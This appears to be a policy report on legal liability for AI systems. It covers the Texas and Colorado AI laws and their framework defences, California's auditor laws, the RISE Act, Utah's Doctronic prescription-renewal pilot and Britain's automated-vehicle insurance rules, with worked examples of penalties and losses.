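The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill that became the Act, applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. But most of its prohibitions depend on intent. Under the codified text in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may:

- develop or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime
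- develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, such as a race or religion
- develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of infringing rights under the US Constitution
- develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes
- intentionally develop or distribute a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child.

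Public bodies face extra limits on scoring people's social behaviour and on identifying people from biometric data. They must also tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, and healthcare providers must tell patients when their treatment involves AI.

The refund agent's ordinary mistakes break none of these rules. An agent that wrongly refused most requests written in Spanish would break them only if someone had intended to discriminate. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent, so the state would need further evidence, such as an email or a written instruction. The applicants suing Workday rely on disparate impact, which would not be enough under the Texas law.

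### From complaint to penalty

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. After a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the office can demand information about the system's purpose, training data, performance, known limitations and safeguards. If the attorney general concludes a company has broken the Act, the office must send written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if, within those 60 days, it fixes the violation and sends the office a statement with evidence of the fix and of any policy changes needed to prevent another violation.

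| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---:|
| Curable but not cured, or a breach of the company's written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

Suppose a manager at the invented retailer tells the refund agent to reject requests from Black shoppers, which federal civil rights law forbids, and the agent rejects 100 requests. The penalty is at most $12,000 if a court treats the instruction as one curable violation, but $8 million to $20 million if it treats each rejection as a separate, uncurable violation. The Act does not settle how to count violations, or whether a retailer can cure past discrimination by paying the refunds late. In either case, the state receives the penalty, not the shoppers, who are owed $8,000.

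### When following NIST's guidance helps

A defendant escapes liability under the Act if it "discovers a violation" through feedback from someone who believes one has occurred, through testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

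Complying with NIST's guidance is therefore a defence only when the company also finds the violation through its own internal review.

| How the retailer discovers the manager's instruction | Does it follow a recognised framework? | Does the defence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A shopper complains | No | Yes |
| A tester attacks the agent and exposes it | No | Yes |
| An internal review finds it | No | No |
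| An internal review finds it | Yes | Yes |
| The retailer never discovers it | Yes | No |

Summaries of the clause differ because it is awkwardly ordered, with the condition about NIST before the mention of "an internal review process". Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a blog post for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the Act as giving a defence to companies that comply with NIST's framework. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, by the law firm Wiley, is closer to the text, listing compliance as one way of discovering a violation. Both leave out the internal review. A court could read the clause more generously, but it would have to ignore the words "an internal review process".

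Under the feedback route, a company might argue that it discovered the problem by reading the attorney general's notice, since the notice comes from somebody "who believes a violation has occurred". A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would protect almost every defendant and make the penalties pointless.

The defence has limited practical value. A company that intended to discriminate already knows it did, so the defence mainly helps an organisation that uncovers wrongdoing by its own staff. Even then, the organisation can avoid liability by fixing the violation within the 60-day cure period, whether or not it has followed NIST's guidance. The defence matters most when a violation can't be cured, and unlike the cure period, it does not expressly require the company to fix anything.

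A company would also have to prove its compliance. NIST issues no certificates, and the Act does not define "substantially". A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could help, because that standard probably counts as another recognised framework. It is less clear whether AIUC-1 qualifies.

### Suppliers, deployers and victims

A separate defence protects a company if another person uses its AI system in a prohibited way, even if the company has not tested the system or followed a framework. In the example, this defence would protect the model provider and the agent vendor, because the retailer's manager gave the instruction. For its own defence, the retailer would need to have discovered the violation or cured it.

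If an engineer at the vendor had secretly written the same rule into the product, the vendor would be the main target. The retailer could reply that it never intended to discriminate, and the model provider could still rely on the misuse defence.

These defences apply only to actions by the state under the Act. The Act gives individuals no new right to sue, but the rejected shoppers could still sue the retailer under federal civil rights law, and somebody injured by an AI service could still sue for negligence. So a company with a valid defence avoids paying the state, while existing contracts and insurance policies still determine who bears the victims' losses.

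Following NIST's guidance may still help a company in a private lawsuit, as evidence that it took reasonable care. Fryc cites decisions in which courts considered industry standards when judging whether a defendant took such care, without treating them as conclusive. In one case, a court allowed punitive damages against a manufacturer that had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money. A claimant can also cite a widely used standard as evidence against a company that ignored it.

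### Colorado's defence and its removal

The Colorado General Assembly passed a broader AI law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), with a defence that was harder to use. To qualify, a company had to discover a violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review, and cure it. The company also had to otherwise comply with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equally strict alternative, or with a framework chosen by the attorney general. As in Texas, the defence applied only to enforcement by the attorney general.

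President Trump criticised Colorado's AI law in an executive order of December 2025, and in April 2026 an AI developer, x.AI, challenged it in federal court with the Justice Department's support. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) lists the main duties the replacement removed, and the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* shows that it also removed the framework defence.

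| Provision | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | Removed |
| Risk management programmes and annual impact assessments | Yes | Removed |
| Defence based on a recognised framework | Yes, after discovery and cure | Removed |
| 60 days to cure after notice | No | Yes, until 2030, unless the violation is knowing or repeated |
| Division of fault between developer and deployer | Not addressed | According to relative fault |
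| Contract that indemnifies a company for its own discrimination | Not addressed | Void |

The new law applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. It would cover a tool that screens job applicants, but not the refund agent. The employer would have to tell applicants about the tool, explain a rejection within 30 days, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Complying would not protect the employer against a discrimination claim, because the law expressly provides that compliance is not a defence to a breach of any other law.

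The law voids any contract term that has the "effect" of indemnifying a company for its own discrimination, which changes the position described earlier for supplier indemnities. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. The vendor cannot enforce a contract that makes the employer pay the vendor's $60,000, though it can insure against that liability. If the employer had used the tool for something the vendor never intended, the vendor would not be liable under these rules. The ban on indemnities would not apply to the vendor either, provided it had supplied the required documentation. The law is less clear about liability caps, because lawyers could disagree about whether a low cap has the effect of an indemnity.

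The statute replacing the Colorado AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. Draft rules published in October kept the January date. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, replied that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

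Colorado may produce useful evidence on cure periods. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies failed to fix violations in time and how many cases the office brought. The Texas Act has no similar requirement.

### Independent verification organisations

The defences in Texas and Colorado both let a company present its own account of its compliance. Under one version of the licensing idea that CSIS supports, courts would also give weight to approval from licensed assessors, called independent verification organisations. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill.

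As first proposed, SB 813 would have given developers of certified systems a legal presumption in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under a presumption of due care, the court starts by assuming that the developer was careful, and the victim has to produce evidence that it was not. Suppose a certified agent's bad advice causes a shopper $40,000 of damage, and the expert evidence she needs to overcome the presumption costs $50,000. She has no financial reason to sue, even if she would win.

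Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily amended SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted version. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that sets requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither that description nor the news coverage mentions a presumption of due care, so developers cannot assume the law provides one.

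Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out covered audits. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That sounds more like a management audit than a test of how often an agent gives wrong answers. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

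OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Illinois's approach is more direct than California's voluntary framework or Connecticut's licensing pilot. A law signed in July requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

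Fryc describes bills in three other states, Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, that would shield companies from private product liability lawsuits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system according to industry best practice, then send the attorney general a data sheet covering its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework based on outside standards. In the refund service, the retailer could therefore earn protection with much less testing than the vendor, even though the retailer decides what the agent may do.

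### The RISE Act

The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity instead of a presumption. The immunity would cover errors by AI products that professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and accountants, use to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its intended behaviour, tell professionals about its known limitations, and keep this information current. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

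Suppose an accountant relies on an AI product's mistaken tax calculation and a client loses $50,000. The client could still sue the accountant for negligence, but the developer would be immune, so the accountant or her insurer would bear the loss. Supporters of the immunity can argue that she was hired to exercise judgment, can check the calculation and usually carries insurance. But she can't tell from a list of known limitations which answer is wrong. If the same error affects 1,000 accountants, each of them has to catch it separately, even though the developer could correct it once for everyone.

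The bill would not protect the suppliers of the refund agent, because no professional stands between the agent and the shopper.

### What a stronger defence would do to incentives

The main argument for these proposals is that companies can't easily tell how much care a court will require. A recognised standard gives them a definite target, and legal protection gives them a reason to pay for independent tests. Trout and colleagues favour milder encouragement, with governments recognising effective private standards in official guidance or purchasing rules.

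Full protection can also discourage precautions that the standard leaves out. Suppose an agent vendor expects to cause $100,000 of harm a year. Following a standard would cost $30,000 and prevent $50,000 of the harm. A further precaution outside the standard would cost $10,000 and prevent another $30,000. A vendor liable for all the harm would pay for both and compensate victims for the remaining $20,000. If following the standard gave the vendor complete immunity, it would have no financial reason to take the further precaution, and victims would bear $50,000 of harm a year.

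This problem is worse when the standard is outdated. NIST revises its framework every few years, while a model provider can change its model in a week. A presumption that victims can overcome is less harmful than immunity, because a vendor that ignored an obvious new danger could still lose in court.

Legal protection also does little to influence firms with few assets. The judgment-proof vendor in the earlier example could expect to lose only $5,000 a year, so it would not spend $30,000 on immunity. A richer company would, even if its staff merely filled in the required documents. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that assessors who depend on the companies they assess may accept paperwork alone.

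### Evidence from data security and medicine

Ohio has offered a stronger defence for data security since 2018. A business can defeat a negligence claim over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. When the framework changes, the business has a year to update its programme. In the earlier example of a $2 million data leak, this defence could defeat the shoppers' negligence claims against the retailer, but it would not affect the retailer's contract claim against the vendor.

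Several states have since passed similar laws, but nobody appears to have shown that Ohio's law reduced breaches. Courts have decided few if any published cases on the basis of the defence, partly because many breach lawsuits settle, or fail for other reasons, before a court examines the company's security. Researchers would also learn little from comparing Ohio with its neighbours, since large companies run one security system for customers in every state.

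Medicine provides a more direct estimate. In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon. They estimated that a legal defence for doctors who had followed clinical guidelines would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of the claims, or roughly three.

The defence changes a claim's outcome only if a guideline addresses the disputed treatment, the doctor followed it, and the doctor would otherwise have lost, which makes a low figure less surprising. For example, if a guideline applied in 20% of claims, doctors had followed it in half of those, and a third of those doctors would otherwise have had to pay, the defence would change about 3% of outcomes. As their title suggests, Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might come from doctors following guidelines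 more often and injuring fewer patients. They based this prediction on old claims because Oregon had not tried the defence.

A defence based on NIST's framework could change the outcome of more lawsuits than one based on clinical guidelines. A guideline addresses a particular treatment, while the framework covers how a company manages almost any AI risk, so a defendant could invoke it in most lawsuits. But because the framework is so broad, complying with it is weaker evidence that the company took care over the decision that harmed the claimant.

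## Utah's pilot of prescription renewals by AI

Utah can set aside particular rules for one company for a limited time, whereas the Texas and Ohio defences are permanent and open to any company that qualifies. In October 2025 Utah did this for Doctronic, a startup whose AI system decides whether patients can renew their prescriptions. Normally a doctor makes that decision, signs the prescription, and risks being sued or losing their licence if the decision was careless. The pilot relies on staged supervision, malpractice insurance that pays claims by injured patients, and a partial waiver of the licensing rules.

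### What the state waived

The contract is posted on the state's website as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the office, Doctronic and the state's licensing division have signed it. It lasts 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it early for any reason.

The licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It relaxed several telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was as the named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider.

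This last waiver seems to conflict with what the state tells the public. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence, and the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, a doctor who only lends their name to the AI's renewals would face no discipline for doing so. A patient could still sue that doctor, but might have to prove that the doctor was careless in a case the doctor had never seen.

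The waiver does not limit an injured patient's legal remedies against Doctronic, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the office and the division that arise from the pilot. Utah law allows these agreements to include restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*, but Doctronic's agreement has no such term.

Utah also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

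### How a renewal works

The patient opens a free account. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. An outside service verifies her identity, and she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the name, medicine and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

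The AI then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to her pharmacy. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must approve the renewal before it is sent. If her answers conflict with each other or don't fit the guidelines, the system refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer the renewal to a doctor.

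The AI may not start a new treatment or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The agreement's list of about 190 medicines includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed that patients on three blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. It also proposed asking these patients about signs of bleeding, limiting the first supply to 30 days and requiring a doctor's visit after about 90 days. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or butalbital, a headache medicine.

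Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received but not whether her kidneys still work well enough for the dose. The office considered requiring access to her full health record, then recommended that Doctronic only encourage it or offer a free video appointment. It judged that a strict requirement would improve safety only modestly, because the list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. It also argued that doctors often approve ordinary renewals with little individual review, that Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. A strict requirement could have shut out many patients, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in treating chronic illness, which is the pilot's purpose.

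### From full review to sampling

Under the agreement as signed, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision after it was made. From then on, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. Doctors must now check 250 renewals in each group of medicines, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. Renewals of blood pressure pills, for example, no longer count towards letting the AI renew antidepressants by itself. The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes. If these classes are the groups, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before the AI can renew prescriptions in all of them without prior approval.

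Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a doctor to review them all. If five renewals in that phase were dangerous, a full review would give doctors a chance to find all five, perhaps before the patients had taken many pills. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

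### Results from the first five months

The state published the first results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The published figures are percentages and don't include the number of requests, although Doctronic must report that number to the state every month. The table converts the percentages into counts for an average 100 requests.

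| What happened | Percentage | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 72 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 6 |
| Neither the first nor a second doctor approved | 3% of recommendations | 2 |
| AI referred the patient to a doctor | 28% of requests | 28 |
| Doctor found the referral appropriate | 69% of referrals | 19 |
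| Doctor found the referral overcautious | 31% of referrals | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher agreement rate, 97%, which counts a recommendation as correct if either of two doctors approved it. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Second doctors might have rejected some of the approved cases if they had rechecked those too.

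The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often differ over whether a patient needs another test. However, the reviewers worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about a recent fainting spell, the doctor could make the same mistake, and the case would count as agreement. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

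Before the pilot, Doctronic claimed a much higher rate of agreement with doctors, 99.2% (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). The company's proposal to the state attributes that figure to a study, co-written by Doctronic's two founders, of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The 99.2% is for treatment plans, while the AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Neither number measures how well the system renews prescriptions for long-term medicines.

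About three months after the launch, the office said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incidents. In cases where its AI and doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

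### What a short run can show about rare harms

A doctor approved every prescription during those months, so the lack of serious incidents reflects how the AI and the doctor performed together. It is weak evidence of how the AI will perform when doctors check one renewal in ten.

A sample of 250 renewals is also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If the AI, working alone, seriously harmed one patient in every 1,000 renewals, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

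A rate of one serious injury per 10,000 renewals could still matter if many people use the system. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients could do so in its first year. If 30,000 people each renewed one medicine every 90 days, they would make about 120,000 renewals a year, and at that rate about 12 would lead to serious injury.

The state might never learn of some of those injuries. A patient who bleeds two months after renewing a blood thinner will probably go to a hospital whose staff don't know about the pilot, and she and her doctors may not realize that the bleeding is connected with the renewal. Doctronic must report the harms it becomes aware of, but it may not find out about a case like this.

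The pilot could also prevent injuries. The office's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, blames about 30% of the problem on difficulty in getting prescriptions, including their cost. Faster renewals can solve only part of that, and they may also remove a reason to see a doctor. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems.

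To weigh these effects, researchers could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed the same medicines through a clinic. They would need to count missed doses, hospital admissions and deaths in both groups, including those nobody blamed on a renewal.

### The malpractice policy

Doctronic told Nolan that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, and that the policy ensures the system is held to the same legal standards as a doctor. The insurer's name and the policy's limit, price and exclusions are not public. It is also unclear whether the policy covers only the company or also the doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions.

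The office says in its FAQ that before companies enrol a patient, they must either self-insure or have malpractice insurance that expressly covers AI-initiated risks. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 contains no such requirement, so the state may have added it later. A company that self-insures pays claims from its own money, so patients have little protection if a startup with few assets causes a large loss.

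It is also unclear whether the policy would pay if the AI made a bad decision but no person had been careless. Malpractice insurance normally pays what the policyholder legally owes, so the answer depends on the courts as well as on the policy's wording. Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a woman whose kidneys are failing, and she has a serious bleed that costs her $400,000. No doctor saw the request, and Doctronic's engineers had tested the system competently. If a court judges the AI as it would a doctor, she can win by showing that a competent doctor would have asked for a kidney test first. If the court instead asks whether anyone at Doctronic was careless, she may lose, and a conventional liability policy would then pay her nothing.

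Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said the courts haven't settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She considers most of the pilot's medicines low-risk but worries that approval for one limited use will quickly lead to much wider uses. Mello belongs to a group that advises the state on AI in healthcare.

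Doctronic's terms of service made the insurance look much less valuable. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who had paid little or nothing in fees, the cap would reduce a $400,000 claim to $200, and the insurer would owe no more. American courts often refuse to enforce such terms in medical care, but the patient would have to pay a lawyer to challenge them.

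In its May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and its slides for the board list clearer terms among the improvements to the pilot. This change may help an injured patient more than the insurance requirement does.

### The Medical Licensing Board's call for suspension

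On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was available to patients. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right, and that without these checks patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen also supported a suspension. It said that licensed clinicians remain liable for their work while AI companies try to avoid equal accountability.

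The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

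The first of these replies answers the board's concern about patients in phase one. But the pilot is meant to find out whether the later phases are safe, and in those phases a doctor will see a renewal only afterwards, if at all. The board did not point to any patient the AI had harmed. The two sides have since formed a working group that comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

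Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, and the office's FAQ mentions up to two, but the office must approve any extension. It does not appear to have announced one, or to have reported that any group of medicines has reached the second phase.

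The state has also approved other pilots. One lets Legion Health renew some psychiatric medicines. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more, for refills, pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne. The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because it lets the AI diagnose patients and start treatment, though only with medicines applied to the skin.

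The acne pilot also has stricter rules than Doctronic's. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The AI can't advance until doctors agree with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of the conditions that should have stopped a prescription. A severe injury would return every case to full review. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a measure but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's results from the first five months would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would pass if either doctor's approval was enough.

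### LumineticsCore, whose maker accepted liability

LumineticsCore, a system made by the American company Digital Diagnostics, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The company has said that it accepts liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance, so a family doctor who uses the system doesn't have to answer for a reading she isn't trained to check.

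The FDA authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018) that the system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Abràmoff founded the company that developed the system, but the trial compared its results with those of an independent centre, whose experts graded more detailed images. Doctronic's reviewers, by contrast, relied on the questions its AI had asked.

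Digital Diagnostics also accepted liability for a much narrower task. Its system checks one kind of image for one disease, so the company could estimate how often it would be wrong before accepting liability. Even so, the system would miss about 130 of every 1,000 patients who have the disease. A patient it missed would probably still need a legal basis for a claim, such as malpractice or a defective product. If the system detected the disease but the clinic never referred the patient to an eye specialist, the clinic would be responsible for that failure.

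## Driverless cars and the transfer of liability to the provider

Britain is moving responsibility for driverless cars by statute, whereas Digital Diagnostics chose to accept liability for its system's eye readings and could stop accepting it. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires the car's insurer to compensate the victim of an accident. Two rules in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are not yet in force. One will require a named company to answer to the government for how the car drives, and the other will protect the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences.

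### The insurer pays first

Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and property damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person in the driving seat can claim too, whereas a driver who crashes an ordinary car through their own mistake usually has nobody to sue. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) calls this arrangement the "single insurer" approach.

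The insurer cannot use the policy's wording to avoid this liability, except that it may refuse to compensate an insured person who made prohibited changes to the car's software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. If the missing update causes an injury to a stranger, the insurer must still pay the stranger, but the policy can let it recover the money from the person who failed to install the update.

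The Act does not cover damage to the automated car itself or purely financial losses, and it limits property claims to £1.2 million per accident. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself at the wrong time.

The rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. No car appears to be on the list yet, so probably no one has received compensation under the rule.

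### The company that answers for the driving

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary will be able to authorise a car that can drive itself "safely and legally" without a person watching the road. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will often be the manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. This company must be reputable, competent and financially sound. It is responsible for ensuring that the car still meets the self-driving test, including after software updates.

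If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can fine the company, order changes, suspend the authorisation or make the company compensate other road users. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information it requires, is a crime. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if correct and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of accident that then kills or seriously injures somebody. For taxis with nobody in the driving seat, the government can also license an operator to detect problems during journeys and respond to them.

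The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person in the driving seat of a car that may prompt them to take over. Sections 46 to 52 protect this person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for other matters, including insurance, unpaid tolls and where they leave the car parked. They also lose the protection if they deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

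The person normally loses the protection if the car prompts them to take over and they do not do so in time. But the car must keep driving safely during the warning period and deal safely with a person who fails to respond. If it does not, and this causes the offence, the person keeps the protection.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first, for listed cars | In force since April 2021 |
| Permits for self-driving taxis and buses | In force since May 15, 2026 |
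| Ban on advertising other cars as "self-driving" | Starts January 7, 2027 |
| Authorised company's duties and penalties | Not yet in force |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Not yet in force |

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft ran until September 9. The government is aiming for deployment by 2027, according to Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

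Meanwhile, it has opened a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, with the first passenger services expected by the end of 2026. If a pilot taxi is not on the 2018 Act's list, anyone it harms cannot use the insurer-pays-first rule and would have to show that somebody was at fault or that the taxi was defective.

### One crash, from the victim to the software supplier

Suppose both Acts are fully in force and a private car is driving itself on a motorway. After a software update, it misreads the signs for a closed lane and hits a van, whose driver suffers £90,000 of injuries and damage. The van driver can claim from the car's insurer without knowing who wrote the update. She has to show only that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash.

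Once a court or a settlement has fixed the amount, the insurer can recover it from anyone else who would have been liable to the van driver. Herbert Smith Freehills points out that this liability depends on existing common law and product liability law. The insurer must therefore prove what the victim did not have to prove under the Act, for example that the update made the car defective. The authorised company's duties to the government do not automatically make it liable to the insurer.

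Suppose the insurer proves its case against the authorised company, which bought the software under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at £30,000.

| Outcome | Victim bears | Insurer bears | Authorised company bears | Software supplier bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insurer has paid but not yet recovered anything | £0 | £90,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Insurer proves that the car was defective | £0 | £0 | £60,000 | £30,000 |
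| The same, but the van driver was 20% to blame | £18,000 | £0 | £42,000 | £30,000 |
| Insurer cannot prove a defect | £0 | £90,000 | £0 | £0 |

In practice the insurer may not try to recover the money. If it has a 50% chance of winning £90,000, the claim is worth £45,000, and experts and lawyers could easily cost more. It would have much more reason to sue if the same update had caused 20 similar crashes among its customers, because one investigation could then support £1.8 million of claims. When the insurer does not sue, car owners pay for the loss through their premiums. The manufacturer may still bear some of it through lost sales, if insurers charge more for a model that crashes often and buyers avoid it.

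The government can act against the authorised company whether or not the insurer sues. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that the company may have to compensate people for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", which the insurer's duty does not cover.

### The data needed for a claim

This whole process depends on whether the car was driving itself. The 2018 Act currently treats a car as driving itself if nobody was controlling it and nobody needed to monitor it. Lawyers could argue at length over whether anybody needed to monitor it. The 2024 Act will replace this test with whether an authorised feature was engaged, which can be checked in a log. Each authorisation must specify how the feature switches on and off.

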